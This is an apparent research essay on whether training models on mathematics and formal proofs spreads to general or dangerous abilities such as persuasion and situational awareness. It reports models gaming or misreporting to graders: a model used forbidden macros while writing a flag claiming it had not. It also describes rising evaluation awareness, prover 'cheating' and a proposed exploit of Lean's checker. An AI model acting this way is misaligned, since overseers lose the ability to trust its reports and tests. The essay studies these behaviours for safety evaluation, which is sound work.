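RL seems to disturb a model less because the model learns from its own attempts. On average, a token chosen by the RL model was only 0.98 places lower in the base model's ranking of likely next tokens, compared with 10.6 places for the SFT model trained on short solutions. In the conference version of their work, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues accordingly revised their explanation and now attribute transfer to "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, whether through RL or supervised learning. SFT on another model's solutions is off-policy, so it can pull the model towards a style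 it would rarely have used.

This finding suggests that it would be hard to turn a broad model into a narrow prover using RL with a proof checker. That training is on-policy, so it would probably leave most of the model's existing abilities in place.

### The same mathematics, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same problems. Most of the mathematics scores improved for both models, but on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. On a couple of those eight tests, the changes were around a point or less and may be noise, but others were larger. Qwen gained 12 points on ACPBench while Gemma lost 4. On ToolUse, which tests whether a model can call outside software correctly, Qwen fell from 30.9 to 22.7 and Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6.

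One ToolUse question asks for facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made the one correct tool call and stopped. After training, it made the same call, then generated a request for the result, further made-up exchanges and a repeat of the call. The scoring program marked this response as wrong. As with the SFT model's email, the score fell more because the model had picked up a new habit than because it had lost a skill.

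The models' starting points may explain part of the difference between them. Qwen was a base model, so it could gain from learning to answer in the expected form. Gemma was instruction-tuned and had mostly learned this already. A fairer comparison would have used two base models or two instruction-tuned ones.

Repeating an experiment on the same model didn't reliably give the same result either. Huan and colleagues found that RL slightly improved Qwen's scores for following instructions and spotting false statements, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that both scores fell by nearly 7 points. Even on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, the two groups' RL models scored 55.7 and 33.1, so differences of a few points between these studies mean little.

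Both models also scored lower on a test of whether they refuse harmful requests, with Qwen falling from 74.0 to 66.3 and Gemma from 77.1 to 75.9. So training on mathematics may weaken a safety behaviour even when it adds no dangerous skill.

### Reweighting strategies the model already has

To explain these mixed results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They divide an answer into choosing a strategy, such as algebra or an exhaustive search, and carrying it out. Let π₀(z | x) be the probability that the model chooses strategy z for question x before training, and π(z | x) the probability afterwards. If training used a single question x, the probability of choosing z for a new question x′ would be

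π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) · [π(z | x) / π₀(z | x)]ᶜ.

The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent c measures how much the model's internal descriptions of the two questions overlap. With many training questions, the formula has one such factor for each, and the factors are multiplied together.

Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and search half the time, both on the training question and on a new one. Training raises its use of algebra on the training question to 90 per cent, which is odds of 9. If c is 0.5, the odds that it uses algebra on the new question rise from 1 to 3, the square root of 9, or 75 per cent of the time. Its chance of success on the new question then rises by half if the question needs algebra and falls by half if it needs search. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm another, and two models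 with different starting habits can move in opposite directions.

The theory also explains why SFT does more damage. RL rewards every strategy that leads to a correct answer, so among those strategies the model largely keeps using the ones it already favored, whereas SFT trains it only on the strategies the teacher demonstrated. The teacher in this experiment was a Qwen model. The Gemma model trained on its solutions got worse on all fourteen tests outside mathematics, and the smaller Qwen model got worse on ten.

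Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after reinforcement learning, and had another AI system group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, while the trained model used one of them, binary search, in all 16 answers.

But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies might be new, or the base model might use them rarely, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A strategy that the base model used 5 per cent of the time would have a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

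### One attempt and a thousand

The number of attempts also matters. If a model has probability p of solving a question in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Pass@N is the chance that a model answers a question correctly at least once in N attempts, averaged over a set of questions. Raising the chance of success on each attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would hardly affect the score for a single attempt, but would raise the chance of at least one success in 1,024 independent attempts from about 10 per cent to about 64 per cent.

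The reweighting account may also explain results on BoxNet, an automatically checked reasoning task that the base model rarely solved. After RL on mathematics, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for one attempt and from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent for 1,024 attempts. On this account, training only made rare successful strategies more common, though the gains can look like a new ability to solve problems that had been beyond the model.

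Training can also make a model stop using a useful strategy. One programming question asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After RL on mathematics and code together, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. Yet its average single-attempt success rate on questions of this kind rose from 19.7 to 31.6 per cent.

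Anyone measuring a dangerous ability would want to know both how often a model succeeds on a single attempt and how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts. An attacker who can easily check each attempt needs only one success, so a low single-attempt score may understate the danger.

The theory has serious limits. It assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't establish that RL never creates new ones, only that reweighting existing ones would be enough to produce results like these. It also assumes that training doesn't change the model's internal description of a question. In its simplest form, it assumes that the training questions don't overlap, which is unrealistic for thousands of similar competition problems. It doesn't provide a practical way to predict which skills a particular training run will improve, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues mostly apply it to individual results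 after the fact.

The researchers tried to forecast scores from the amount of training by fitting curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The mathematics scores followed the curves well, but the programming and planning scores were less predictable. A developer who forecast a run's side effects from its early steps could therefore easily be wrong.

### Which subjects help which

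Other groups have compared mathematics with code, puzzles, law and medicine, and their results don't fully agree. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller Qwen base model with RL on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1 to 24.1, while its average score on programming fell from 67.5 to 60.6. They concluded that training on mathematics helps with puzzles but often harms coding.

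Both parts of that conclusion need qualifying. The programming average combines two tests of writing short programs. The model's score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on one and fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on the other. A model that had become worse at programming would be unlikely to improve so much on the first. Only the second test's prompt included worked examples, so the fall may be due more to the prompt than to programming skill. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved Qwen's programming, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues found the same.

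Most of the gain on puzzles came from a test called Zebra, on which the base model's score rose from 0.27 to 21.5 after training. When Li and colleagues repeated the training on an instruction-tuned version of the model, its Zebra score fell slightly from 31.5. This suggests that the base model mainly learned how to present its answers. The other puzzle test, about people who always lie or always tell the truth, is better evidence of real transfer because both versions of the model improved on it, by about 9 and 15 points.

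Li and colleagues also measured how much a prompt's format can affect scores. They trained the instruction-tuned model on the liar puzzles using one template, the standard text that surrounds each question. The model then scored 73.2 on MATH500 with that template and 1.8 with Qwen's usual one. No plausible change in mathematical ability could explain that gap. Studies that don't control for format may therefore be measuring its effects rather than the transfer of reasoning skill.

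In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on six subjects, using 3,000 examples from each. They used the same system prompt throughout and trained each model until its scores levelled off, so that it would have finished learning to follow the instructions. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the models were trained on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when the model was trained on that kind of task.

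They attribute this to the models' pretraining data. Qwen's data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any kind of reasoning could help it use what it had learned. The data included much less of the other three domains, so Qwen needed direct training on them. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea of reweighting. If it is right, it is bad news for safety, because general-purpose models are also pretrained on a lot of text about people and computers. But a study that included law and medicine suggests that familiarity with a domain isn't enough by itself.

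In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects they were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. One model trained on code gained 30 points in code and lost 23 in other subjects. The 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in code and one in knowledge-based subjects such as law and finance.

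Training on mathematics helped with code, and vice versa, but neither helped much with knowledge-based subjects such as law and finance. Training on those subjects did help with mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues describe mathematics and code as structured because solutions follow exact logical steps, whereas law and finance require judgement about ambiguous or incomplete information.

Persuading someone, or planning around what other people will do, seems closer to law than to algebra. These results are therefore evidence against the prediction that formal skill spreads widely, and they fit the human studies of practice, in which training helped mainly with similar tasks. But they are not evidence that a prover would naturally stay narrow, because the effects varied so much with the starting model and the data. That variation is closest to what supporters of separation by design expect.

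### What small, broad models can't show

The models in these experiments were small by the standards of frontier developers, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and their training was short. The longest main run that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used for their comparisons had 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. That is about 1.6 million attempts, mostly at competition questions. A superhuman prover would need far more training on far harder problems, and might have to learn general methods that these models did not need.

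Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which is some evidence that size alone makes little difference. But both models are small, and the pattern could change at a scale that no academic group can afford to study. None of the tests measured persuasion, attacks on computers or a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The closest were ACPBench, ToolUse and BoxNet, which are much simpler than acting in the world.

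The other limit, which more training would not remove, is that all these models had already been trained on a huge amount of general text. When Huan and colleagues' RL model improved slightly on healthcare exams, it could not have learned the medicine from mathematics problems, so it must have made better use of facts it already had or become better at answering exam questions. The experiments can show which abilities mathematics training brings out in a broadly trained model, but not which ones it would create in a model trained only on mathematics.

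Small gains don't refute the claim that strong formal reasoning requires general capability, because the models may already have had the general skills that mathematics needs. Large gains on every test wouldn't have proved the claim either, since the starting models already had the knowledge those tests required. A prover trained only on formal statements would be a better subject for the experiment, but it couldn't read the questions on any of these tests.

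## Whether reasoning training brings persuasion and situational awareness

Persuasion and situational awareness are the dangerous capabilities that look least like mathematics. If practice at mathematics improved even these two, that would be strong evidence that formal skill brings general capability. Each has several parts, and mathematics could plausibly train only some of them.

| Capability | Part | Could mathematics train it? |
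|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A model of the listener | No |
| Persuasion | Facts about the subject | Only if the subject is mathematical |
| Persuasion | Fluent language | A little, if solutions are in ordinary language |
| Persuasion | Practice on people | No |
| Situational awareness | Facts about AI systems | No |
| Situational awareness | Inference from cues | Probably |
| Situational awareness | Use of the conclusion | Possibly, if a program grades the answers |

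Situational awareness has more in common with mathematics than persuasion does. Suppose a model has to handle a company's email, and the inbox contains both evidence of a crime and the password needed to hide it. Working out that this is a test takes inference, which training in mathematics might improve. But the model also has to know that developers test AI systems with invented scenarios, which it cannot derive from mathematics.

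### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk with 76,977 adults in Britain and argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The gains below are in points on that scale.

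| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| A reward model that picks the replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26, possibly zero |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

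Further training therefore mattered more than size. The newer version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. This counts against the idea that persuasiveness simply rises with general capability. The comparison doesn't show how reasoning training affects persuasiveness, because the companies don't disclose how they trained these models after pretraining.

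Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the listener saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A theorem prover also generates many candidates and keeps those a proof checker accepts. But a proof checker can be built from the rules of logic alone, while the reward model had to be trained on conversations with people. Mathematical training therefore can't supply the reward model, though it might make a model better at producing candidate replies.

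Checkable claims seem to matter most. The more of them a model made, the more persuasive it was, and their number explained 44 per cent of the variation between the experimental conditions. The claims didn't have to be true. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But even to invent a believable figure about hospital waiting lists, a prover with no facts would have to learn what hospitals and waiting lists are.

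Information about the individual listener added very little, though researchers disagree on this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the result with a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. These experiments measure only the value of knowing about a particular person. The models already had a great deal of information about people in general, so the small effect doesn't suggest that a model could persuade without that general information.

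### AI against expert persuaders

Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policies by text with an AI or a human, while a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

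The AI systems changed people's opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen online workers did, 5.6 points more than the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 such workers, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They outperformed 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

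Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Its claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however, because the coached debaters matched this slower AI while making far fewer. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of about 4.6.

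A prover could easily be as fast, but the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world when slowed down, and that required fluent English and information about British politics. Every AI in these experiments was a general-purpose model, so the results are strong evidence that such models are dangerous persuaders but reveal almost nothing about where the ability came from.

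### Thinking about the grader

Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns tests. The most direct evidence that reasoning training increases it comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first described the relevant training run in a September 2025 paper on training models not to scheme. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined it more closely. During this run, the share of o3's responses to alignment tests in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. (An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

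The run was RL aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention several training environments but don't list the tasks. Some may have been mathematical, but the rise could equally have come from programming or any other task OpenAI graded, so it isn't evidence about mathematics in particular.

The rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent may not be evidence of a new ability either. When the researchers asked the model to tell records of tests from records of real use, it did not become significantly better at this during the run. Training seems to have made the model think of tests more often without making it better at recognizing them. This fits the theory that RL mostly reweights strategies a model already has. In this case, the reweighting would have multiplied the odds of the model thinking of tests by about 13.

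Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or monitoring that lies outside the story of the task. It increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on one test metagaming became steadily more common while reasoning length stayed about the same. Incentives explain more of the increase, as one scenario showed. The model's references to being tested increased during training when it was informed that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it, but not when a low score would.

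In its reasoning, the model also used the word "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything connected with tests or AI safety. This is a clue about where its facts came from, because it would not have learned that name by practising algebra.

These results are relevant to provers because RL with verifiable rewards always involves a grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about the grader generally helps a model get high rewards, so heavy RL on capable models might select for it. The incentive is probably weaker in formal proving than in programming. A model whose code has to pass hidden tests gains by guessing what they check, but Lean's kernel has no hidden criteria, and the surest way to satisfy it is to find a proof. The incentive is in between for a model that gives only a final answer to a mathematics problem, since it can benefit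 from guessing what kind of answer the examiner expects.

Counting what a model writes about tests can miss thoughts it doesn't write down. Between the end of this run and o3's release, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in a scenario about falsifying records. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

### Awareness that a model does not voice

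Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Anthropic applied it to simulated scenarios, excluding those that mentioned testing. The model showed evaluation awareness in 7.6 per cent of its turns, usually without writing about it, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous.

For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's use of the model for coding. Seven (roughly 0.3 per cent) showed unspoken awareness, and none showed it in writing. The gap suggests the model can partly distinguish tests from real work. But the tests were much more dramatic than ordinary coding, and Anthropic accepts that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes situations. A second method of detecting awareness agreed only weakly with the first.

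The awareness had some effect on behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with it in an earlier version of the model, misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly through helping people with harmful requests. Apollo's researchers found that removing the OpenAI model's reasoning about tests led to more covert behaviour, as one of them reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

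Anthropic also found two cases in its training records, neither involving mathematics, where Mythos Preview seemed to be thinking about a grader without writing about it. In one, the model had instructions not to use macros, small scripts that automate a program. It used them anyway and added a line to its code that read `No_macro_used=True`. Descriptions of its internal activity referred to misleading a checker. Anthropic calls such cases rare and did not test whether these thoughts caused the behaviour.

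Later models continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about grading, both with only modest effects on behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the commentator thezvi, notes that results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, conflicted with this, though Anthropic seemed confident that those results were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more written evaluation awareness than in earlier models. But each new Claude model is better than the last at many things besides mathematics, and has probably been trained on more text about how companies test AI, so we can't tell from the trend which of these changes is responsible.

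Evaluation awareness may arise without reasoning training. The Apollo speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* believed that it came mostly from alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from capabilities training in the OpenAI run. If so, a developer could cause it by training a model to behave well.

### An experiment on mathematics alone

None of these studies measured persuasion or situational awareness before and after training on mathematics alone, and neither did the transfer experiments on Qwen and Gemma. Such an experiment would need no new methods. Researchers would start with one base model and train four copies of it for the same number of steps:

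- one with RL on mathematics problems that have a final answer
- one with RL on Lean proofs
- one with RL on a graded subject that involves no mathematics, such as spelling puzzles
- one on easy questions that teach only how to present an answer

The spelling copy would show whether any effect comes from mathematics or just from having a grader. The copy that learns only presentation would help rule out the false gains that distorted many of the transfer results. Researchers should also repeat each run several times, since similar runs on the same model have given quite different scores.

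All the copies and the base model would then take the same tests. Persuasion tests need human listeners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model trained without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Each copy should also argue both freely and with limits on its speed and length, because training on mathematics can make a model write more. Longer messages can hold more claims, so a copy might become more persuasive without understanding people any better.

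For situational awareness, researchers should measure a model's ability to recognize tests separately from its tendency to consider whether it is in one. They could measure the ability by asking each copy to sort records of tests from records of real use, and the tendency by counting how often it raises the possibility of a test unprompted. They should examine each copy's internal activity as well as its writing.

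A copy might also have an ability that it doesn't display, so the researchers would fine-tune every copy on the same small set of examples and test it again. For persuasion, examples alone may not be enough, because SFT on persuasive conversations barely helped in the 2025 experiments. A reward model that picks the replies would be a better way to bring the ability out. Let S be a copy's score before this step and S* its score afterwards. Then

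visible effect = S(mathematics) − S(presentation only)

hidden effect = S*(mathematics) − S*(presentation only).

If only the visible effect is positive, training on mathematics probably led the model to use an ability it already had. If the hidden effect is positive too, the training probably added something, and if that effect grows as the model gets better at mathematics, that would be good evidence that formal skill brings general capability. If both effects stay near zero while the mathematics scores rise steeply, that would be much better evidence than anyone has now that provers can stay narrow. If reasoning about tests becomes as common in the copy trained on spelling as in the copy trained on mathematics, the grader is the more likely cause.

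The persuasion tests would be the expensive part. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their changes in opinion. If σ is 20, which is only a guess, detecting a gain as large as the one from ten times more computing power (1.59 points) would take about 2,500 people per group. Four copies, tested before and after the extra fine-tuning and with and without limits on length, make 16 groups and 40,000 people, about half as many as took part in the 2025 experiments.

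As an easier first step, a company could publish how often its models' written reasoning mentions graders during training, with separate rates for mathematics and programming. Anthropic could do this because it already reviews its training records for such reasoning. The mathematics rate would show whether models think about the grader while doing mathematics, though it would not measure persuasion or hidden ability.

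## What specialized provers can do outside proving

The experiment described above would need new training runs, but anyone can already download and test several specialized provers, including Goedel-Prover-V2. According to *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the prover's developers started from Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3-32B and trained it with SFT on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then with RL on Lean alone. At tasks outside proving, Goedel-Prover-V2 should be at least as good as Qwen3-32B if formal skill brings general capability, and much worse if provers naturally stay narrow.

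### Finding an answer before proving it

*Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on AMBER, a set of 200 Lean problems in applied mathematics. In 118 of them, the model only has to prove a theorem. In the other 82, it must first construct something, then prove that its construction is correct. These tasks involve finding the answer to a problem (42 tasks), designing an algorithm (21) or rewriting a problem in a standard form that is easier to solve (19).

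One example asks for the lowest point of

f(x) = ½ xᵀAx − bᵀx,

where x is a list of n numbers, b is a fixed list, and A is a matrix that makes the graph of f bowl-shaped. With a single variable, this is ½ax² − bx, which is lowest at x = b/a. In general the slope is Ax − b, so the lowest point is x* = A⁻¹b.

A model can prove that the function has a minimum without finding it. The function rises in every direction far from the centre, so any minimum must lie in some closed, bounded region, where a standard theorem guarantees that a continuous function has one. Yang and colleagues found that language models often take this shortcut. AMBER tries to prevent it by leaving two blanks in the Lean file. The first is a definition that receives only A and b and must return the answer, and the second is a proof that this answer is the minimum.

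Each model had 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Type | Solved, out of 200 | Convex analysis, out of 50 | Other three fields, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | General-purpose | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | General-purpose | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Goedel-Prover (32B) | Specialized | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Kimina-Prover (72B) | Specialized | 8 | 2 | 6 |

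None of the five models solved any of the 100 hard problems. Yang and colleagues attribute the provers' lower scores to "tactical overfitting". The provers trained on huge numbers of proofs written with tactics, which are commands that move a Lean proof forward. According to Yang and colleagues, this training made them good at finishing proofs but worse at following instructions, so they often skipped the definition and treated the whole task as a theorem to prove. In one case, Kimina-Prover used a tactic to introduce variables that already existed. Yang and colleagues call this a lack of "situational awareness", meaning only that the model lost track of its place in a Lean file.

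The diagnosis is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Yang and colleagues say that the provers' performance dropped most on algorithm design and changes of representation, yet they don't publish scores for each type of task. Most of the gap between the provers and the general-purpose models comes from convex analysis, which has one algorithm task and no changes of representation. The rest of those tasks are in the other three fields, where the provers did about as well as the general-purpose models.

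The gap is also small. Even if DeepSeek's model solved the same eight problems as a prover and four more, chance would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. And the comparison didn't include Qwen3-32B, Goedel-Prover's base model, so AMBER can't show how specialization changed Goedel-Prover.

### Knowledge, wording and unfinished proofs

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the skills that go into a proof. Their benchmark has 321 university-level problems, 298 of which they translated into Lean. For many problems, they also wrote a version that asks for an answer in ordinary language and a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea would help most. The scores below are percentages.

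| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 1.3 | 25.9 | 53.1 |
| The same model after SFT | 9.1 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| The same model after RL | 11.3 | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT (an earlier version) | 10.6 | 4.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT proved the same share of theorems, but GPT-5.4 was far better at everything else. Goedel-Prover-SFT did about as well as random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, judging by Yuan and colleagues' published example, which has five options. Formal skill at this level therefore doesn't guarantee even a closely related informal skill.

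The three DeepSeek-Prover rows are more informative because they compare versions of the same model. Training on proofs raised its direct-answer score by 11 points and lowered its multiple-choice score by 19. The model probably became worse at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than losing knowledge of which theorems a problem needs, since it also became better at solving problems.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They told four models which theorem or idea would be useful, then asked for a Lean proof. The hint helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially lowered the scores of two Goedel provers. The provers may not have understood the hint, or they may have done worse because the prompt was unfamiliar, and either could happen without any loss of mathematical ability.

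Yuan and colleagues also had experts reword 30 problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original wording and none only in the new wording. If rewording made no difference, a split that one-sided would happen about one time in 32, so one such result among 14 models isn't surprising. The reworded problems may also be harder. In one original, the task is to prove that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle. In the reworded version, it is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points, which also requires the fact that the two descriptions are equivalent.

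Real projects require another kind of proof. Mathematicians who write Lean often mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 of these gaps from active projects. With 32 attempts at each, Goedel-Prover-V2 filled 11.3 per cent and a small Kimina-Prover 7.7 per cent. Qwen 3, from the family that Goedel-Prover-V2 came from, filled 8.1 per cent, and four leading general-purpose models filled between 13.2 and 20.5 per cent. With only one attempt, Goedel-Prover-V2 filled 2.7 per cent, less than Qwen 3's 5.0 per cent and the 8.4 per cent that Lean's automatic tactics filled without AI.

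Letson and colleagues suggest that the provers struggled because they had trained mostly on competition problems, on whole theorems instead of gaps, and on older versions of Lean. Developers could fix all three with different training data, so the result doesn't establish a lasting limit.

Provers do better on problems like those they trained on. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that general-purpose reasoning models did much worse than specialized ones on standard collections of competition and textbook theorems. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 21.9 per cent of the MathAdv theorems, about twice as many as GPT-5.4. This pattern suggests that these provers' skill is narrow even within Lean, which counts against the idea that formal skill transfers widely.

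### Lost, hidden or never learned

Like the models trained on informal mathematics, a prover that fails a task may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill and someone could bring it back.

Chung and colleagues tested this directly with tool use. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard measures how well a model calls outside software. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4 per cent on it, while Goedel-Prover-V2 scored almost nothing, even with explicit instructions to use tools. The researchers then fine-tuned the prover on 100 examples in which a model searched Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and used the results in a proof. Although the examples contained no other kind of tool, the prover's score rose from 4.6 to 83.8 per cent. The share of the loss that it recovered was

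(83.8 − 4.6) / (89.4 − 4.6) ≈ 93 per cent.

After training on 100 examples of searching a mathematics library, the prover could use unrelated software again. The original SFT had used about 18,000 times as many examples. It is very unlikely that the 100 examples taught the prover this skill from scratch, so most of it must have survived the SFT. This is a problem for the argument that narrow training removes whatever a task doesn't need, because a great deal of narrow training hid an unneeded skill here without removing it.

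Restoring the skill did little harm to the prover's ability to prove theorems. Its score with 32 attempts rose from 21.5 to 25.8 per cent on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, and fell from 84.0 to 82.0 per cent on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. Anyone who can download a prover's parameters could do something similar.

The result may not apply to every skill. Qwen3-32B, the model the prover was built from, generated the tool-use part of the examples, which may have made recovery easier. Calling a tool is also partly a matter of formatting a request correctly, whereas detailed facts about people or computer networks might be easier to destroy and much harder to restore.

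Some apparent losses are also avoidable. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025), a very small language model trained only on mathematics fell from 81.0 to 16.5 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among the test's three possible answers would have scored about 33 per cent. Mixing examples of the old task into the training prevented the fall and left the gain in mathematics unchanged.

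A third possibility is that the prover never had the skill. In *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), experts graded the ordinary-language proofs that models wrote before translating them into Lean. On 100 hard algebra problems, the general-purpose DeepSeek-R1 got 71 per cent right and the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got 39 per cent. The prover's ordinary-language proofs were about as accurate as those of DeepSeek-V3, which developers had trained from the same base model as the other two, so the prover probably hadn't lost a skill. R1 could sometimes find and repair a flaw in its own argument, whereas the prover tended to start again or rephrase the same mistake. R1 had probably gained a skill that training on formal proofs didn't provide, which is good evidence against the idea that such training improves reasoning in general.

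Specialization did not improve the prover's behavior, either. After failed attempts, its output sometimes included doubts about whether the problem was correct. Jiang and colleagues also report "conscious cheating behaviors" that they did not find in the other two models.

### A fair test of a prover

AMBER, MathAdv, SorryDB and FATE contain only mathematical tasks. Even a check for side effects may cover only mathematics. *OptProver* (2026), for example, describes a prover trained further in optimization, and its "out-of-domain" tests are two other collections of theorems. Tool use is part of sustained autonomous action, but a model can call software correctly without being able to plan, persuade anyone or break into a computer.

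An adequate battery would cover all five dangerous capabilities.

| Capability | Test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Run a simulated project in which deliveries fail and people change their minds | Add puzzles with all the rules stated, to separate planning from world knowledge |
| Persuasion | Hold text conversations with volunteers | Limit every model to the same speed and length |
| Situational awareness | Answer questions about how developers test AI, and sort records of tests from records of real use | Ask for the same facts in several formats |
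| Cyber attack | Break into practice computers on an isolated network, and exploit a bug planted in a copy of Lean's kernel | Score the two tasks separately |
| Sustained autonomous action | Complete a long software project with tools | Restore tool use first |

The planted bug is an especially useful test for a prover because exploiting it requires neither English nor any knowledge of computers. A prover could fail every other cyber test and still get an invalid proof past the checker that people rely on.

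The main control should be the exact model the prover was trained from. Comparing Goedel-Prover-V2 with GPT-5.4 mixes the effect of specialization with differences in size, data and money, but comparing it with Qwen3-32B largely avoids this. A second control should be a general reasoning model trained from that same model. FATE already includes a set of DeepSeek models related in this way.

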